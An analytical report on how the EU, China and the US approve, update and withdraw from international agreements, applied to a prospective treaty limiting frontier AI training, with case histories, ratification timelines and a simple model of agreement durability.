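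Parliament can still undo this later, as it did in a dispute over bank data. SWIFT, a company based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used legal orders to get records from SWIFT's American data centre so it could trace terrorist funds. At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped storing its European data in the US, so the US needed an agreement to keep its access.

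The EU and the US signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, the day before the Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament a veto over agreements of this kind. It began to apply provisionally on 1 February 2010. Ten days later, despite heavy American lobbying, Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, and the rejection ended its provisional application. Members objected to bulk data transfers and to weak legal protection for Europeans, and many also resented the timing of the signature.

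The two sides negotiated a new agreement within months. It required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check that each American request met the agreement's conditions. Parliament approved it on 8 July by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions, and it entered into force on 1 August, less than six months after the rejection. The rejection delayed the agreement but led to stronger safeguards. Since then, the Commission has usually waited for Parliament's consent before letting major trade agreements apply provisionally, as it did with CETA, even though Article 218 does not require this.

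### Updating an agreement

Once an agreement is in force, the EU can accept many changes to it without repeating the whole procedure. Under Article 218(7), the Council can authorise the negotiator in advance to approve modifications if the agreement lets them be adopted through a simplified procedure or by a joint body. The Council can attach conditions to this authorisation. For an AI agreement, it could let the Commission accept a new computing threshold within a set range and require a Council vote on anything outside it.

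Article 218(9) covers decisions by a joint body that have legal effects. The Commission proposes a position, the Council adopts it, usually by qualified majority, and the EU's representative votes accordingly. The Council plans to use this procedure for the rules of the AI convention's Conference of the Parties. Parliament must be kept fully informed but has no veto, which makes updates faster but less democratic. The procedure does not cover changes to the agreement's institutional framework, such as giving a joint body new powers, so those changes may need Parliament's consent again.

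A new international threshold might also require a change to EU law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can adjust that figure unless Parliament or the Council objects. If negotiators linked the threshold in an AI agreement to this power, it could change fairly quickly both internationally and within the EU.

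### How the EU leaves an agreement

Article 216 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* makes the EU's agreements binding on its institutions and member states, and the Court of Justice has held that they rank above ordinary EU legislation. A later EU majority therefore cannot override an agreement simply by passing a conflicting law, as Congress can in US courts.

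This protection is limited for the AI convention because the Court will normally strike down an EU law for conflicting with an agreement only if the relevant provision is clear and precise, and the convention consists largely of general principles. The EU can therefore change the law that implements the convention while remaining a party to it. On 7 May 2026, eight days before the EU ratified, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on changes to simplify the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

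The EU can also suspend an agreement quickly. Under Article 218(9), the Council can do so on a proposal from the Commission or the High Representative, without Parliament's consent. In September 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended an agreement that had made it easier for Russians to get visas. It acted three days after the Commission's proposal.

Article 218 has no separate procedure for leaving an agreement permanently. When the EU left the Energy Charter Treaty, its institutions followed the same steps as for joining, which resembles the "mirror" rule that Harold Koh proposes for the US. The 1994 treaty protects foreign investments in energy and lets investors bring claims against governments before international arbitrators. Critics argued that this made it more expensive for governments to phase out fossil fuels.

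The Commission proposed in July 2023 that the EU and all its member states leave the Energy Charter Treaty together. Some governments wanted to stay and modernise the treaty, which delayed the decision for months. Under a compromise in 2024, the EU would leave, while member states could remain and support the modernised version. Parliament consented to the exit on 24 April 2024 by 560 votes to 43, with 27 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 30 May. The EU gave notice in late June, and its exit took effect a year later, on 28 June 2025.

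The process took almost two years from the proposal to the exit, whereas a US president could have sent the notice on the first day. One case is weak evidence about how durable EU agreements are, but it shows how many institutions have to agree before the EU leaves one. The exit covered only the EU. Because the treaty was a mixed agreement, each member state that wanted to leave had to give its own notice. Several, including France, Germany and Poland, had already left.

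The EU still has some obligations under the treaty. Under the "sunset clause", investments made before a party leaves keep their protection for another 20 years, which for the EU means until June 2045. The EU and most of its members have declared that the clause does not apply to claims by EU investors against EU countries, but investors from Japan or Switzerland can still bring claims.

Italy had already faced a claim under such a clause. It left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016, and the following year the British oil company Rockhopper brought the claim over a refused offshore drilling permit. In 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 on procedural grounds unrelated to Italy's withdrawal.

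## How China approves an agreement

China recently approved an AI agreement much faster than the EU approved the Council of Europe's convention. On 6 November 2026 the NPCSC voted to ratify the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed and will host in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The vote came 113 days after China signed the agreement, while the EU took 593 days from signing the convention to the final decision by the Council of the EU.

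However, this was an easy case because the agreement puts almost no limits on AI. China has taken years to ratify many other agreements, and it still has not ratified two major treaties it signed in the 1990s.

### Who approves what

China's Constitution divides power over international agreements among three institutions. The State Council, led by the premier, concludes agreements with other countries. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC) decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements", and whether to end them. The president, currently Xi Jinping, then ratifies or ends them in accordance with the NPCSC's decision. The full National People's Congress has almost 3,000 deputies and normally meets once a year, so it leaves these decisions to the 170 or so members of the NPCSC.

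The Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (1990) sets out the steps. Before talks begin on an important agreement, the Foreign Ministry, often with another ministry, prepares a Chinese draft and sends it to the State Council for approval. If the talks change the draft substantially, the negotiators must go back to the State Council. After signature, the Foreign Ministry submits the final text to the State Council, which refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC). If the NPCSC agrees, the president signs the instrument of ratification, the foreign minister countersigns it, and the Foreign Ministry exchanges or deposits it.

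The State Council examines an important agreement before and after the negotiations. Chinese negotiators therefore know before they sign that the State Council accepts the main terms, whereas a US president may sign a treaty without knowing whether 67 senators will support it.

Many agreements never reach the NPCSC. The State Council approves some of the less important ones, and others only have to be filed with the State Council or, if a single ministry made them, with the Foreign Ministry.

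The 1990 law appears never to have been amended. The Foreign Ministry still publishes the original text, and the State Council updated the procedure in 2022 through its own measures rather than a new statute.

### Which route an AI agreement would take

Article 7 of the 1990 law lists the treaties and agreements that need the NPCSC's decision:

1. political treaties, such as treaties of peace or of friendship and cooperation
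2. those on territory and borders
3. those on extradition and judicial assistance
4. those with provisions that differ from Chinese law
5. those that the parties have agreed to make subject to ratification
6. others that require ratification

A demanding AI agreement would probably fall into the fourth category. If it let foreign inspectors enter a data centre or examine a model, for example, it could conflict with China's laws on state secrets and data security. The NPCSC would then have to decide, because the State Council cannot approve an agreement with such a conflict by itself. The NPCSC can ratify the agreement despite the conflict, and it can also change most of the laws concerned.

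The fifth category gives negotiators some control over China's procedure. If they write that the agreement is subject to "ratification", it must go to the NPCSC. If they write "approval", the State Council can decide, unless the agreement falls into another of the six categories. Under Article 12, the State Council also decides on "acceptance" of a multilateral treaty. The Paris Agreement allowed states to use any of these three procedures, and China chose ratification.

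An agreement does not go to the NPCSC just because it is economically important. In November 2020 China signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 countries that produce almost a third of the world's output. The State Council approved it, and China deposited its instrument of approval five months after signing.

A binding limit on AI training would almost certainly go to the NPCSC, since the other parties would want a ratification clause and the limit would probably require changes to Chinese law. The State Council could approve an agreement to exchange test methods or report incidents, and a ministry might be able to conclude a narrow one itself. The understandings that Xi and Donald Trump reached in 2026 appear to be political commitments, so they did not need this procedure.

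### The 2022 measures

The State Council's measures took effect on 1 January 2023. They specify ten types of treaty that must go to the NPCSC, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), compared with six in the 1990 law. They also require government lawyers to review a text before anyone signs it. If they find a conflict with Chinese law or China's existing international obligations, the lawyers must consult the Ministry of Justice. Officials should therefore know before signature whether an AI agreement would require a change in the law.

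The measures set time limits for many steps, including starting negotiations, submitting a signed treaty to the State Council and preparing the instrument of ratification, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022). None of the limits it lists applies to the State Council's review or the NPCSC's decision, so a treaty can wait at either stage for as long as the leadership wants.

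The Foreign Ministry normally asks the governments of Hong Kong and Macao for comments on a multilateral treaty, and China may ratify a treaty without applying it to them. In 2014, for instance, China ratified a treaty on performers' rights but left Hong Kong out for the time being. However, a treaty on defence or foreign affairs applies to both territories, as does one whose nature or terms require it to cover the whole country. An agreement limiting AI training would need to state that it covers both, or a company might be able to move a prohibited training run to Hong Kong.

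### Where the decision is made

The most important requirement in the 2022 measures is that officials must report a treaty to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests in fields such as diplomacy, the economy or security. A limit on frontier AI would surely qualify. The Central Committee has about 200 full members and usually meets once or twice a year, so a smaller group of leaders presumably makes the decision. The most likely groups are the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and the Party's foreign affairs commission, both led by Xi. The premier and the NPCSC's chairman, Zhao Leji, also sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, so the people who run the formal procedure help to make the political decision.

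For example, Xi announced the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July, as a Foreign Ministry spokesman recalled in a Yicai report of 9 November 2026. A legislator who voted against ratification in November would have been opposing something the president had already announced publicly.

The NPCSC does not always approve domestic laws. In April 1999 an amendment to the Highway Law fell one vote short, because a bill needs the support of more than half of all members and many had abstained. But there is no well-known case of it voting down a treaty.

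Outsiders can see only the last few steps. On 27 August 2026, the Council of Chairpersons, which manages the NPCSC's agenda, heard a report on members' discussion of an extradition treaty with Hungary, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). The NPCSC voted to ratify the treaty the next day. Xinhua's reports did not describe the members' arguments or give a vote count. Outsiders also do not always get advance notice. NPC Observer's *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress*, a page on a website tracking the legislature, links to an article in The Diplomat that found more bills had passed without prior notice since 2020.

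The NPCSC's decision on the AI organisation is a single sentence that approves the agreement China's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July and attaches no reservation. The US Senate's resolution on New START contained pages of conditions from which Russia could learn what worried American senators. A government negotiating with China would learn little from the NPCSC and more from whether Xi had publicly endorsed the agreement.

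### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Other signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. By 9 November there were 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify, and work to set up the organisation was still under way.

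The agreement covers the organisation's aims, structure, membership and decision-making. The state broadcaster CCTV reports that its priorities are helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in governing AI. According to CCTV, joining will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists organised by DigiChina at Stanford University, describes that month's conference as a crucial chance for Beijing to promote an alternative model for global AI development.

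China had good reason to ratify quickly, since it had proposed the organisation, would host the headquarters and had to give up very little. Even so, the NPCSC did not ratify the agreement at its first opportunity, a session that ended on 28 August, 43 days after the signing. Ratification took 113 days, which shows how long the process can take when China wants an agreement. It is weak evidence about an agreement that would restrict Chinese developers or the armed forces.

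### How long ratification takes

The NPCSC usually meets about every two months, so its timetable causes little delay. In 2026 it closed sessions on 26 June (Xinhua, *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session*, 2026), 28 August and 6 November. An agreement that is ready for a vote should therefore wait about ten weeks at most, and about a month on average. The NPCSC can also meet at very short notice. In July 2023 it announced a special session one day in advance and used it to remove the foreign minister, Qin Gang.

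Members spend little time on each treaty. In 2022 the NPCSC held six sessions totaling 19 days, about a week less than usual, according to NPC Observer's *Year in Review* (2022). In its annual report the following March, the NPC Standing Committee (2023) counted decisions on 14 treaties and important agreements, an average of more than two per session. Most of the sessions' time went to legislation.

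Waiting times nevertheless vary greatly. Some of the dates below come from Foreign Ministry (外交部) records, including *中国参加国际公约情况一览表(1875-2003)* (2003), which lists the international conventions China had joined, and *2014年中国参加的多边公约一览表* (2015), the list for 2014. The judicial assistance dates come from China Justice Observer's *China-Congo Bilateral Treaty on Judicial Assistance in Criminal Matters Ratified* (2022).

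| Agreement | China signed | NPCSC approved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention founding the International Organization for Mediation | 30 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 28 days |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 113 days |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 3 September 2016 | 134 days |
| Protocol on mines and booby traps | 14 September 1981 | 8 March 1982 | 175 days |
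| Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances | June 2012 | April 2014 | 22 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | December 1996 | almost 4 years |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organization convention against terrorism | June 2009 | December 2014 | 5½ years |
| Judicial assistance treaty with the Republic of the Congo | July 2016 | October 2022 | over 6 years |

These eight cases show the range of waits but not the typical one. The three fastest had the leadership's attention. The mediation body, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong, and the AI organisation were both Chinese initiatives. The NPCSC approved the Paris Agreement on the day that Xi and Barack Obama held their joint ceremony in Hangzhou, just before China hosted a G20 summit.

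The slowest cases were not especially controversial. China helped found the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security group that includes Russia, yet it took five and a half years to ratify the group's convention against terrorism. The delay seems to have come from a lack of urgency, which probably also explains much of the EU's delay over the AI convention.

China has twice timed the final step to match the US. The NPCSC approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 30 December 1996, but China waited until 25 April 1997 to deposit its ratification, the same day as the US. The two countries also joined the Paris Agreement together. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but China could well delay joining an AI agreement until it was confident the US would join too. How quickly China joined could then depend more on the US Senate's timetable than on the NPCSC's.

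China can also write domestic rules quickly. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the NPCSC approved the convention, whereas the US ratified before it had an implementing law. Relying on existing statutes, Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI services in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. A strict limit on training might need a new law, but the NPCSC could pass it in the same session as the agreement.

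The NPCSC can give its consent before negotiations end. In August 2000 it authorised the State Council to finish the talks on joining the World Trade Organization, on the basis of agreed principles, and provided for the president to ratify the result. China signed the accession protocol on 11 November 2001, delivered its ratification the same day and became a member a month later. A similar authorisation for an AI agreement would almost eliminate the delay between signature and ratification.

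### Signed but never ratified

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. By 2000 the government had said it had submitted the treaty to the legislature, but more than 26 years later the NPCSC has still not approved it. The treaty cannot enter into force until certain states, including China and the US, ratify it. In September 2025 a draft declaration for a conference of the treaty's supporters expressed deep concern that its prospects remained unclear almost 30 years after it opened for signature.

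Outside analysts usually attribute the delay to the US, which has not ratified the treaty either. China would gain little by binding itself first, and it says it has not tested a nuclear weapon since July 1996. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this explanation, since China completed its ratification on the same day as the US. But nobody outside the leadership can be sure, because the NPCSC, unlike the US Senate, has not voted on the treaty.

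China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified it. Officials have said for years that they are preparing domestic law for ratification. The covenant protects free expression, fair trials and the right to take part in public affairs, so full compliance would require far-reaching changes to Chinese law and perhaps to the political system. China did ratify the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which it signed in October 1997. The NPCSC approved that covenant in February 2001 with a statement that China would apply the right to form trade unions consistently with its own laws.

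An AI agreement could stall for either reason. Beijing might wait for the US Senate, or it might sign an agreement with intrusive inspections and then delay ratification while officials argued over state secrets. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention would not oblige China to admit inspectors in the meantime.

### How China leaves an agreement

Under Article 19 of the 1990 law, amending, ending or withdrawing from an agreement follows the same procedure as concluding it, with any necessary adjustments. If the NPCSC had approved the agreement, the State Council would refer the withdrawal to the NPCSC, and the president would act on the NPCSC's decision. If only the State Council had approved the agreement, it could also decide to withdraw.

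Chinese law therefore sets a rule close to the "mirror" rule that Harold Koh proposes for the US. On paper, a Chinese commitment is harder to reverse than an American one, because a US president can usually withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. This also gives China's partners a reason to insist on a ratification clause, which would involve the NPCSC in both approval and exit.

In practice the extra steps offer little protection against withdrawal. If the leadership wanted to leave, the State Council and the NPCSC would almost certainly agree, and the July 2023 session shows how quickly the NPCSC can act. The steps would mainly make a withdrawal public, through an NPCSC vote. They would also prevent a single ministry from taking China out of the agreement.

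Article 19 also does not cover a decision to stop complying while remaining a party. The 2023 Foreign Relations Law may make such a decision easier to justify at home, because it bars the government from carrying out treaties in ways that harm national sovereignty, security or the public interest. A Chinese ministry could cite that provision to refuse a data centre inspection. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the refusal would still violate the agreement.

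### Does one-party rule make commitments last?

One argument for the durability of Chinese commitments is that no election can replace the Communist Party with an opponent of the agreement, so a partner does not have to plan for a reversal every four years. Xi has led the Party since 2012, and in 2018 China removed the presidency's two-term limit. China has belonged to the Paris Agreement continuously since 2016, while the US has left it, returned and left again.

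But the same leaders can change their minds. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues with the US and suspended talks on climate change. Xi and Joe Biden agreed to resume high-level military contacts only in November 2023. China needed no formal approval to stop these talks because they weren't required by treaty. A channel for reporting AI incidents could close in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two countries might need it most.

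Officials can also lose their posts under one-party rule. At the session that approved the Hungary treaty, the NPCSC removed Zhang Youxia as a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister* (2026). At the session that approved the AI organisation, it removed the minister of industry and information technology. A foreign government that had negotiated with either of them would have needed to build a new relationship, even though China's formal commitments stayed the same.

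China has also remained a party to agreements while disputing what they require. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling under the convention against its claims in the South China Sea. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the 1984 Sino-British declaration on Hong Kong's future no longer had practical significance. Since 2021 Britain has considered China to be in continuing breach of the declaration, which China denies. In data like Julian Nyarko's on how long US agreements last, both agreements would count as still in force.

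Chinese courts would be unlikely to make the government comply. The Administrative Litigation Law bars them from hearing suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. They do apply treaties in commercial disputes, but the general status of treaties in Chinese law is unclear. Zhao Jianwen (2010) argued that treaties rank below the Constitution and above ordinary statutes, but acknowledged that neither scholars nor the legal system had settled the question. The Foreign Relations Law settled part of it by barring treaties from contradicting the Constitution. It was the first statute to define how the two relate, according to an official study of the draft, but it did not settle whether a treaty overrides an ordinary statute.

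China's lack of independent courts may matter little for withdrawal, because American courts have not kept a president in a treaty either. It could help China carry out an agreement, since a Chinese developer would have little chance of persuading a judge to block a limit on training. The larger difference is that violations would be harder to discover in China. If a US government quietly let a favoured company exceed the limit, a rival company, a member of Congress or a journalist might expose it. Their Chinese counterparts would take serious risks by accusing the government of breaking an agreement on national security, so the other parties would have to rely on inspections and their own intelligence.

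## Combining approval routes and exit terms in one agreement

An agreement can use more than one approval route. A US president could put part of it into effect at once and ask Congress to approve the rest, and the text could make some commitments easier to withdraw from than others. The value of this mix depends on how much durability a government gives up for speed, which a small calculation can help show.

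### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose a government tries one route, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, the agreement binds the country after a delay of *T* years, and from then on it has a constant yearly risk *h* of ending. Over the next *H* years, the expected time in force is:

*p* × (1 − *e*^(−*h*(*H* − *T*))) / *h*

The part after *p* is the average time an approved agreement lasts within the remaining *H* − *T* years. Multiplying by *p* accounts for attempts that fail.

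The inputs in this table are invented. They only illustrate a route that is quick and fragile, one that is slow and durable, and one in between.

| Route | *p* | *T* (years) | *h* | Expected years in force, out of 5 | Expected years in force, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Majorities in Congress | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Article II treaty | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

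Over five years, the president's agreement does best because it is likely to happen and starts within about five weeks. The treaty fails seven times in ten, and takes 18 months when it succeeds. Over 20 years, the risk that an agreement ends matters more. An agreement with a 0.25 yearly risk of ending lasts four years on average, so the second decade adds almost nothing. Approval by Congress overtakes the president's agreement at a horizon of a little over eight years, and the treaty overtakes it at about 16.

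With these inputs, the treaty's expected time in force never exceeds that of an agreement approved by Congress, though both approach *p*/*h*, or ten years, over a very long horizon. For the treaty to have the longer expected time in force over 20 years, its chance of approval would have to rise from 30 percent to about 44 percent. A president choosing between the two should therefore first assess how likely each is to get the votes it needs.

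The result also depends heavily on the 0.25. If the president's agreement ended only as often as the average executive agreement in Julian Nyarko's data, about 1.7 percent a year, it would be in force for 15 of the 20 years and easily beat both alternatives. The 0.25 reflects an assumption that a contested AI deal would be more like the Iran nuclear deal, which the US left after less than three years.

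The model leaves out the strength of the terms. It values a year of exchanging incident reports the same as a year of verified limits on training, although a president acting alone can offer incident reports much more easily than verified limits. If a year under the president's agreement is worth less than about three-quarters of a year under one that Congress approved, Congress's route has the higher value even over five years.

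The risk of an agreement ending also changes over time, which a single value of *h* doesn't capture. An agreement that Donald Trump made alone in December 2026 might be fairly safe until January 2029 and then face most of its risk in a new president's first weeks. A single value also leaves out how partners respond to the approval route. China might offer less to a president whose successor could cancel the deal, or it might leave first.

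### Starting quickly and legislating later

A president could make an agreement alone and then ask Congress for a statute. Suppose, with the same invented inputs, that Congress votes after nine months, that approval cuts the yearly risk to 0.05, and that a refusal leaves the president's agreement unchanged. If neither step affects the other's chances, the sequence gives 3.5 expected years out of five and 8.2 out of 20, more than any single route.

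The weak point is the assumption that the first step doesn't affect the chance that Congress approves the agreement. Over 20 years, the sequence still does better than going straight to Congress unless the first step lowers that chance from 50 percent to below about 28 percent. Over five years, it does better even if Congress is certain to refuse.

A first step could make the later vote easier to win. Officials would learn whether the monitoring works, and companies already complying might want a law that binds their competitors too. But the first step could also make the problem look solved, or tie the agreement so closely to one president that the other party opposes it.

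A provisional agreement can last for decades. In 1947 the US and 22 other governments agreed to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally while they finished the charter of a permanent trade organisation. President Harry Truman brought the US in under an existing trade statute. Congress never approved the organisation, and Truman gave up on it in 1950. For years Congress wrote into its trade laws that it neither approved nor disapproved of GATT. The provisional agreement nevertheless lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

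Something similar happened in arms control. The US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and in 1976 both said they would observe the cap while the treaty awaited ratification. The Senate did not consent until 1990. Doubts about verification caused much of the delay, so informal compliance may not have been the reason. In both cases the first step survived without a vote for far longer than its makers intended. This suggests that a first step can be durable, but that the second may come much later than planned.

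An AI agreement may need the second step more than these did, because the first would leave private training largely unrestricted. In early October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large US technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Supporters of a law could cite the accord as proof that companies can live with limits, while opponents could argue that it makes a law unnecessary. The November understanding on military AI is even less useful as a trial because, as Udinmwen noted, neither government has explained how it will work.

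A president could keep up the pressure for a vote by giving the initial presidential agreement an expiry date. If the agreement lapsed after 18 months without a statute, the sequence would give about 7.0 expected years out of 20 instead of 8.2. The expiry date would be worth having only if it raised the chance of approval from 50 percent to more than about 61 percent.

Negotiators could also divide the agreement according to who has to act. Governments could start exchanging test methods and reporting incidents as soon as they signed, while duties on companies waited until each party had the necessary law. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked roughly like this in the US. The Senate consented in March 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first rules that August under an existing statute, and Congress passed a fuller law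 in 1990.

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty allows much less time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also give each party 120 days from entry into force to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Congress took about 18 months after ratification to pass the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, so to meet the 120-day limit, the US would need to pass its statute before the agreement entered into force.

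Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take the chips by eminent domain, the power to seize private property for public use. The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation, but that requirement doesn't authorise the president to seize property, and after the steel seizure case a president would want a statute that does.

The MIRI draft also sketches a hypothetical gradual path. The US and China would begin with a declaration by their leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports once a year and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only in the third stage. A US president could make the declaration alone, but notification of training runs would probably require a law, so Congress would have to act before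 the first limit on training.

Congress could also act before the negotiations end, by passing a waiting-period statute or a law that takes effect when a condition is met. For example, it could pass limits on training that would begin only when the president certified that China had accepted equivalent ones. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president suspend duty-free imports after finding that another country's tariffs were unfair. In the model, cutting Congress's delay from nine months to five weeks raises the expected time in force only from 1.9 to 2.2 years out of five. The larger benefit may be that China would know what Congress would accept before making its own concessions.

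### Changing the terms without a new vote

An AI agreement that needed a new vote for every change could soon be out of date. Under the MIRI draft, the head of its technical body could change the training thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council, at first just the US and China, approved it. The council could also amend the agreement itself by consensus, without ratification.

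A president could accept such an amendment through the US seat on the council, but US courts might not enforce it against companies. The main case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), concerned the Montreal Protocol. In 1997 the parties had agreed that developed countries would stop producing and using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses the parties accepted as critical. In March 2004 they allowed the US 8,942 tonnes for such uses, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced. They also said governments should take existing stocks into account. The EPA permitted the full 7,659 tonnes. An environmental group sued, arguing that the agency should have subtracted the stocks.

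The appeals court ruled for the EPA. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the parties' later decisions were "not 'law'" that a federal court could enforce. The protocol had left the details of the exemption open, so it was an agreement to agree, and those later decisions were political commitments. Randolph gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he argued, nobody would think they had changed US law.

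Randolph also thought that a ruling the other way would raise serious constitutional problems, because it would let an international body make US law or amend a treaty without the Senate. The court didn't have to decide that question. In a separate opinion, Judge Harry Edwards stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not settle, for example, whether the US would have to follow the judgment of an international tribunal whose authority it had accepted.

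Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post on the case, questioned whether such decisions were only political commitments. Cotter (2008) argued in a law journal that the ruling itself violated the separation of powers. Congress had, after all, told the EPA to grant exemptions only to the extent consistent with the protocol.

The ozone law also suggests a way to give later changes legal force. The protocol distinguishes formal amendments, which need ratification, from "adjustments" to the schedules, which do not. Congress defined the protocol in US law to include adjustments the parties adopted later. Both sides in the case agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on this method. Congress did not rely on it fully for methyl bromide. In 1998 it told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year.

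An AI statute could instead let a US agency set the training threshold within a fixed range and require it to consider the council's decisions. Companies would be bound by the agency's rule rather than the council's decisions, which would avoid most of the constitutional doubt. The agency would have to act faster than the EPA, which took about nine months to turn the March 2004 decision into a final rule. For a 30-day emergency change, the statute would need to let the agency act first and take public comments afterwards.

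The council's power to amend the whole agreement would be harder to accept. China's treaty law requires amendments to follow the same procedure as the original agreement, and the EU's simplified procedure does not cover changes to an agreement's institutions. Negotiators could probably get advance approval in all three places for changing a number within set limits, but not for adding new kinds of obligation.

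### When one side can leave more easily

Parties to an agreement normally have the same notice period, but some take longer than others to decide to give notice. The EU took almost a year to decide to leave the Energy Charter Treaty, while a US president can decide in a day. If both had to give 12 months' notice to leave an AI agreement, the EU could still be bound long after the US had left.

Iran tried to solve a similar problem by seeking a guarantee. During talks in 2022 on restoring the nuclear deal, its foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, urged Congress to issue a "political statement" that the US would stay in the deal, according to The New Arab's *Iran calls for US 'political statement' on commitment to potential nuclear deal* (2022). The Biden administration replied that a sitting president could not bind a future one, Iran International reported. In April 2022, 250 Iranian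 legislators said that Biden's speeches did not count as guarantees and that bodies such as Congress should approve the deal, according to Iran International's *Iranian MPs Call For Credible Guarantees From US For Renewed Deal* (2022). The talks failed, for several reasons.

The statement that Amir-Abdollahian wanted would have had little legal effect, and even formal approval by Congress would not by itself have stopped a later president from withdrawing. A partner in an AI agreement would gain more from a statute requiring US companies to comply with its limits than from a promise that the US would remain a party.

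A partner can also protect itself by controlling the order in which the two sides act. Under the nuclear deal, Iran had to act before it received most of the sanctions relief. A government that doubted the US would stay could insist that American concessions come first and its own hardest-to-reverse steps last. In an AI agreement, China might agree to suspend large training runs, which it could resume, but refuse to destroy chips until Congress had legislated.

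Negotiators can also make one party's exit release everyone else. Any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the main powers' fleets, could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. With a clause like this, the EU would not have to go through its own exit procedure after the US left. But the clause would also let any single party end the agreement, so an AI agreement with many parties might apply it only to an exit by the US or China.

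Hardware could make exits more equal than law does. Scher and colleagues describe devices that would let the US and China permanently shut down each other's chips, and locks that would stop new chips from working unless several countries regularly approved them. Their draft includes neither. Both mechanisms could work even if a court or legislature did nothing, but each government would have to trust that its rival could not misuse them in a crisis.

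### Two sets of exit terms for AI

The MIRI draft makes leaving difficult. It has no end date. A party can leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must send all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries may still use sanctions, cyber operations or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from developing superintelligence.

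In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a limit that the parties would have to reconsider after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which they could safely relax it. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or let the agreement end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

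| Agreement | Duration | Notice | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, perhaps 2 more | 4 months | |
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan's notice ended it for all |
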